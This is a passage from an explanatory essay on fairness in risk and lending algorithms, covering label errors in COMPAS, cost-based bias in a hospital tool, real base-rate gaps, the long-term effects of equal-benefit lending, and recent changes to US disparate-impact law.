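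ProPublica's figures for COMPAS show why. An arrest record misses people who reoffend without being caught. Suppose that 5% of the white defendants, or 123 people, did so. A positive is a high-risk rating, which is bad for the defendant. One end of each range below is the result if none of the 123 had a high-risk rating, and the other end is the result if all of them did.

| Measure for white defendants | As recorded | With 5% unrecorded reoffenders |
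|---|---|---|
| Share rated high risk | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 16.6% to 25.6% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 42.3% to 53.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 59.1% | 59.1% to 73.5% |

Labelling errors cannot affect the share rated high risk, which does not depend on the labels. They can change the predictive value the most. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS relied on predictive values that differed by only about four points. It is therefore more vulnerable to labelling errors than ProPublica's charge, which relied on a 21-point difference in false positive rates.

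These are worst cases, and extra assumptions can make them less extreme. If the tool rated the uncaught reoffenders high risk as often as those who were caught, the false negative rate would stay at 47.7%, the false positive rate would be 20.9% and the predictive value 66.6%. Fawkes and colleagues warn that such assumptions can give a false sense of security, and recommend first running the analysis with as few of them as possible. On the Adult dataset, with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, a classifier trained for equal error rates could in the worst case be as unequal as the measure allows.

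Robustness to label errors is not, on its own, a strong reason to choose equal benefit. Equal benefit is unaffected by errors in the labels because it is measured without them, but this also means it leaves out any accurate information the labels contain.

### One false gap and one real one

Health spending is the best-known example of a misleading label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, so a high score benefited the patient. The tool predicted each patient's future medical costs in place of need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

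But at the same level of illness, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Giving equally sick patients equal chances of referral would have raised the Black share of those referred from 18% to 47%. The tool passed a calibration test because the test used the same faulty label, cost. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer on a label that combined costs with health, which removed 84% of the bias they had measured. This was a better remedy than equal benefit because Black patients were sicker on average, so equal shares would have given them too little.

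The gap is real for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. All American states screen newborns for it, so differences in who gets tested cannot explain the gap. Ojodu, Hulihan and colleagues (2014), in *Incidence of Sickle Cell Trait*, reported that 73 of every 1,000 Black newborns and 3 of every 1,000 white newborns carried one copy of the gene in 2010. If a test reported the same share of newborns as carriers in both groups, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 70 per 1,000. A false result helps nobody here, so there is no reason to prefer equal benefit in this case.

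Recorded base rates look the same whether or not the difference is real, so a developer needs outside evidence. A blood test provides it for sickle cell, and counts of chronic illness provided it for health spending. For crime, Blum and Stangl point to offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Lenders have a harder task, because they would have to lend to people they normally refuse in order to learn whether those people repay.

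### When the gap is real but unjust

Now suppose that the records are right and 50% of A but only 30% of B would repay. Suppose also that B's members repay less often because employers and banks excluded their parents, so they have lower wages and no family savings. Better data would help the bank predict the effects of this exclusion more accurately, but it would not close the gap in repayment.

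Some people favour equal benefit here as a correction. A bank that lends according to repayment rates passes on the earlier injustice, because B's members then buy fewer homes, build less wealth and leave their children with the same disadvantage. Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, modelled a similar cycle in hiring. In their model, requiring employers to hire equal shares of each group for entry-level jobs lets the disadvantaged group build a better reputation, until the groups reach equality in the rest of the market, where the requirement doesn't apply.

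The best reply is that equal benefit helps the wrong people. When the bank in the earlier example raised B's approval rate from 31% to 38%, the new loans went to the strongest applicants it had previously refused, who had a 40% chance of repaying. The members of B hurt most by the exclusion probably had much lower chances of repaying and so got nothing. The 70 people in A who lost loans may have been poor themselves and had no part in the injustice. Grants or help with deposits could reach the right people more directly, and taxpayers could share the cost.

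Equal benefit can also sustain a difference in base rates over the long run. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that if employers meet a quota by lowering their standards for one group, its members may have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the employers' low expectations. Whether equal benefit breaks this cycle or sustains it depends on how people respond, which we can't determine for a particular bank from either model.

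Others would keep a single cut-off out of respect for each person's actual prospects. They argue that the bank did not cause the earlier injustice, and that an applicant can reasonably ask it to look at their own finances instead of their group's history. They may think the gap is unfair but believe that a lender is the wrong institution to repair it.

The weakest point of this argument is its assumption that prospects depend on the applicant alone. As Fawkes and colleagues note, a bank's interest rates affect who defaults. If the bank has charged B's members more, it has helped produce the default rates it now uses to refuse them. A score is also an average over people with similar files, so someone who would certainly have repaid can be refused because others like them did not. Refusals also leave later applicants with shorter credit histories, which makes future accurate predictions less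 favourable to them.

### Can easier loans hurt the people who get them?

A third argument is that more loans may not help B, even if helping B is the right aim. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, measured a group's benefit by the later change in its average credit score. In their experiments, a repaid loan raised the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150. A loan therefore helps a borrower on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

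In the running example, B's additional borrowers have a 40% chance of repaying, so each can expect to lose 60 points (0.4 × 75 − 0.6 × 150). The original classifier gives B 240 repaid loans and 70 defaults, which raises its average score by 7.5 points per member. The move to equal benefit was meant to help B, but it reduces this average gain to 3.3 points. B is still better off than it would be with no loans.

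Liu and colleagues distinguish this relative harm from active harm, where a group's average score falls. They tested for both using American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal benefit led it to lend to so many Black applicants that their average score fell. When a default cost ten times as much, equal benefit did not lower their average score.

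How far a bank can lower its cut-off without harming borrowers depends on where the cut-off starts. A bank that loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. It can lower that cut-off to 67% before the additional borrowers lose on average. If it loses only four times as much, its cut-off is 80%, so it has less room to lower it. Lowering the cut-off somewhat can therefore help borrowers when the bank is more cautious than their interests require, but lowering it too far harms them.

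Defenders of equal benefit can reply that a credit score is a narrow measure of welfare. A borrower who defaults after several years may still have gained from having a home or starting a business, and being refused by every bank is also harmful. The study also follows only one round of lending and holds the loan terms fixed, whereas a bank could make defaults less likely by offering smaller loans or lower interest. Liu and colleagues found that fairness requirements do better when the bank underestimates a group's chances of repaying. In the example with lost files, an applicant in B whom the bank scores at 55% actually has a 73% chance of repaying, and would gain from the loan.

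### Where the law compares selection rates

American employment law comes close to a test for equal benefit, but unequal selection rates are only the start of a case. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate (disparate-impact liability). The federal hiring guidelines of 1978 added the four-fifths rule to spot such effects.

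Since 1991, a case has had three steps. First, the claimant shows that a particular practice causes unequal outcomes. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. An employer with an accurate test and a real gap in base rates can therefore often defend unequal selection rates. The third step matters most where equal benefit reduces accuracy only slightly, because a rule with nearly equal selection rates may then be about as effective.

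The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also limits the remedy by forbidding employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out the most accurate way to equalise selection rates. European and British law on indirect discrimination has a similar structure, requiring an objective justification for a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact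 Liability Under Title VII* that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional.

According to the opinion, the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. Under the new reading, unequal results matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department announced that employers can use aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-record checks without fear of breaking the law merely because groups get different results.

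The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, rescinded two documents on 30 June, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The documents were nearly 40 years old, too recent to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. But Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, presumably those from 1978. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

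Employers still face some risk. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ's opinion does not amend the statute or end private or state-law claims.

The Supreme Court is also considering what a comparison of selection rates can prove. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a lawsuit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say that the admissions policy for four selective schools was designed to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the case because Asian American children's share of those admitted was not lower than their share of applicants. The justices agreed in October to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminated against it. If they decide it need not,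 roughly equal selection rates will no longer be enough to defeat such a claim.
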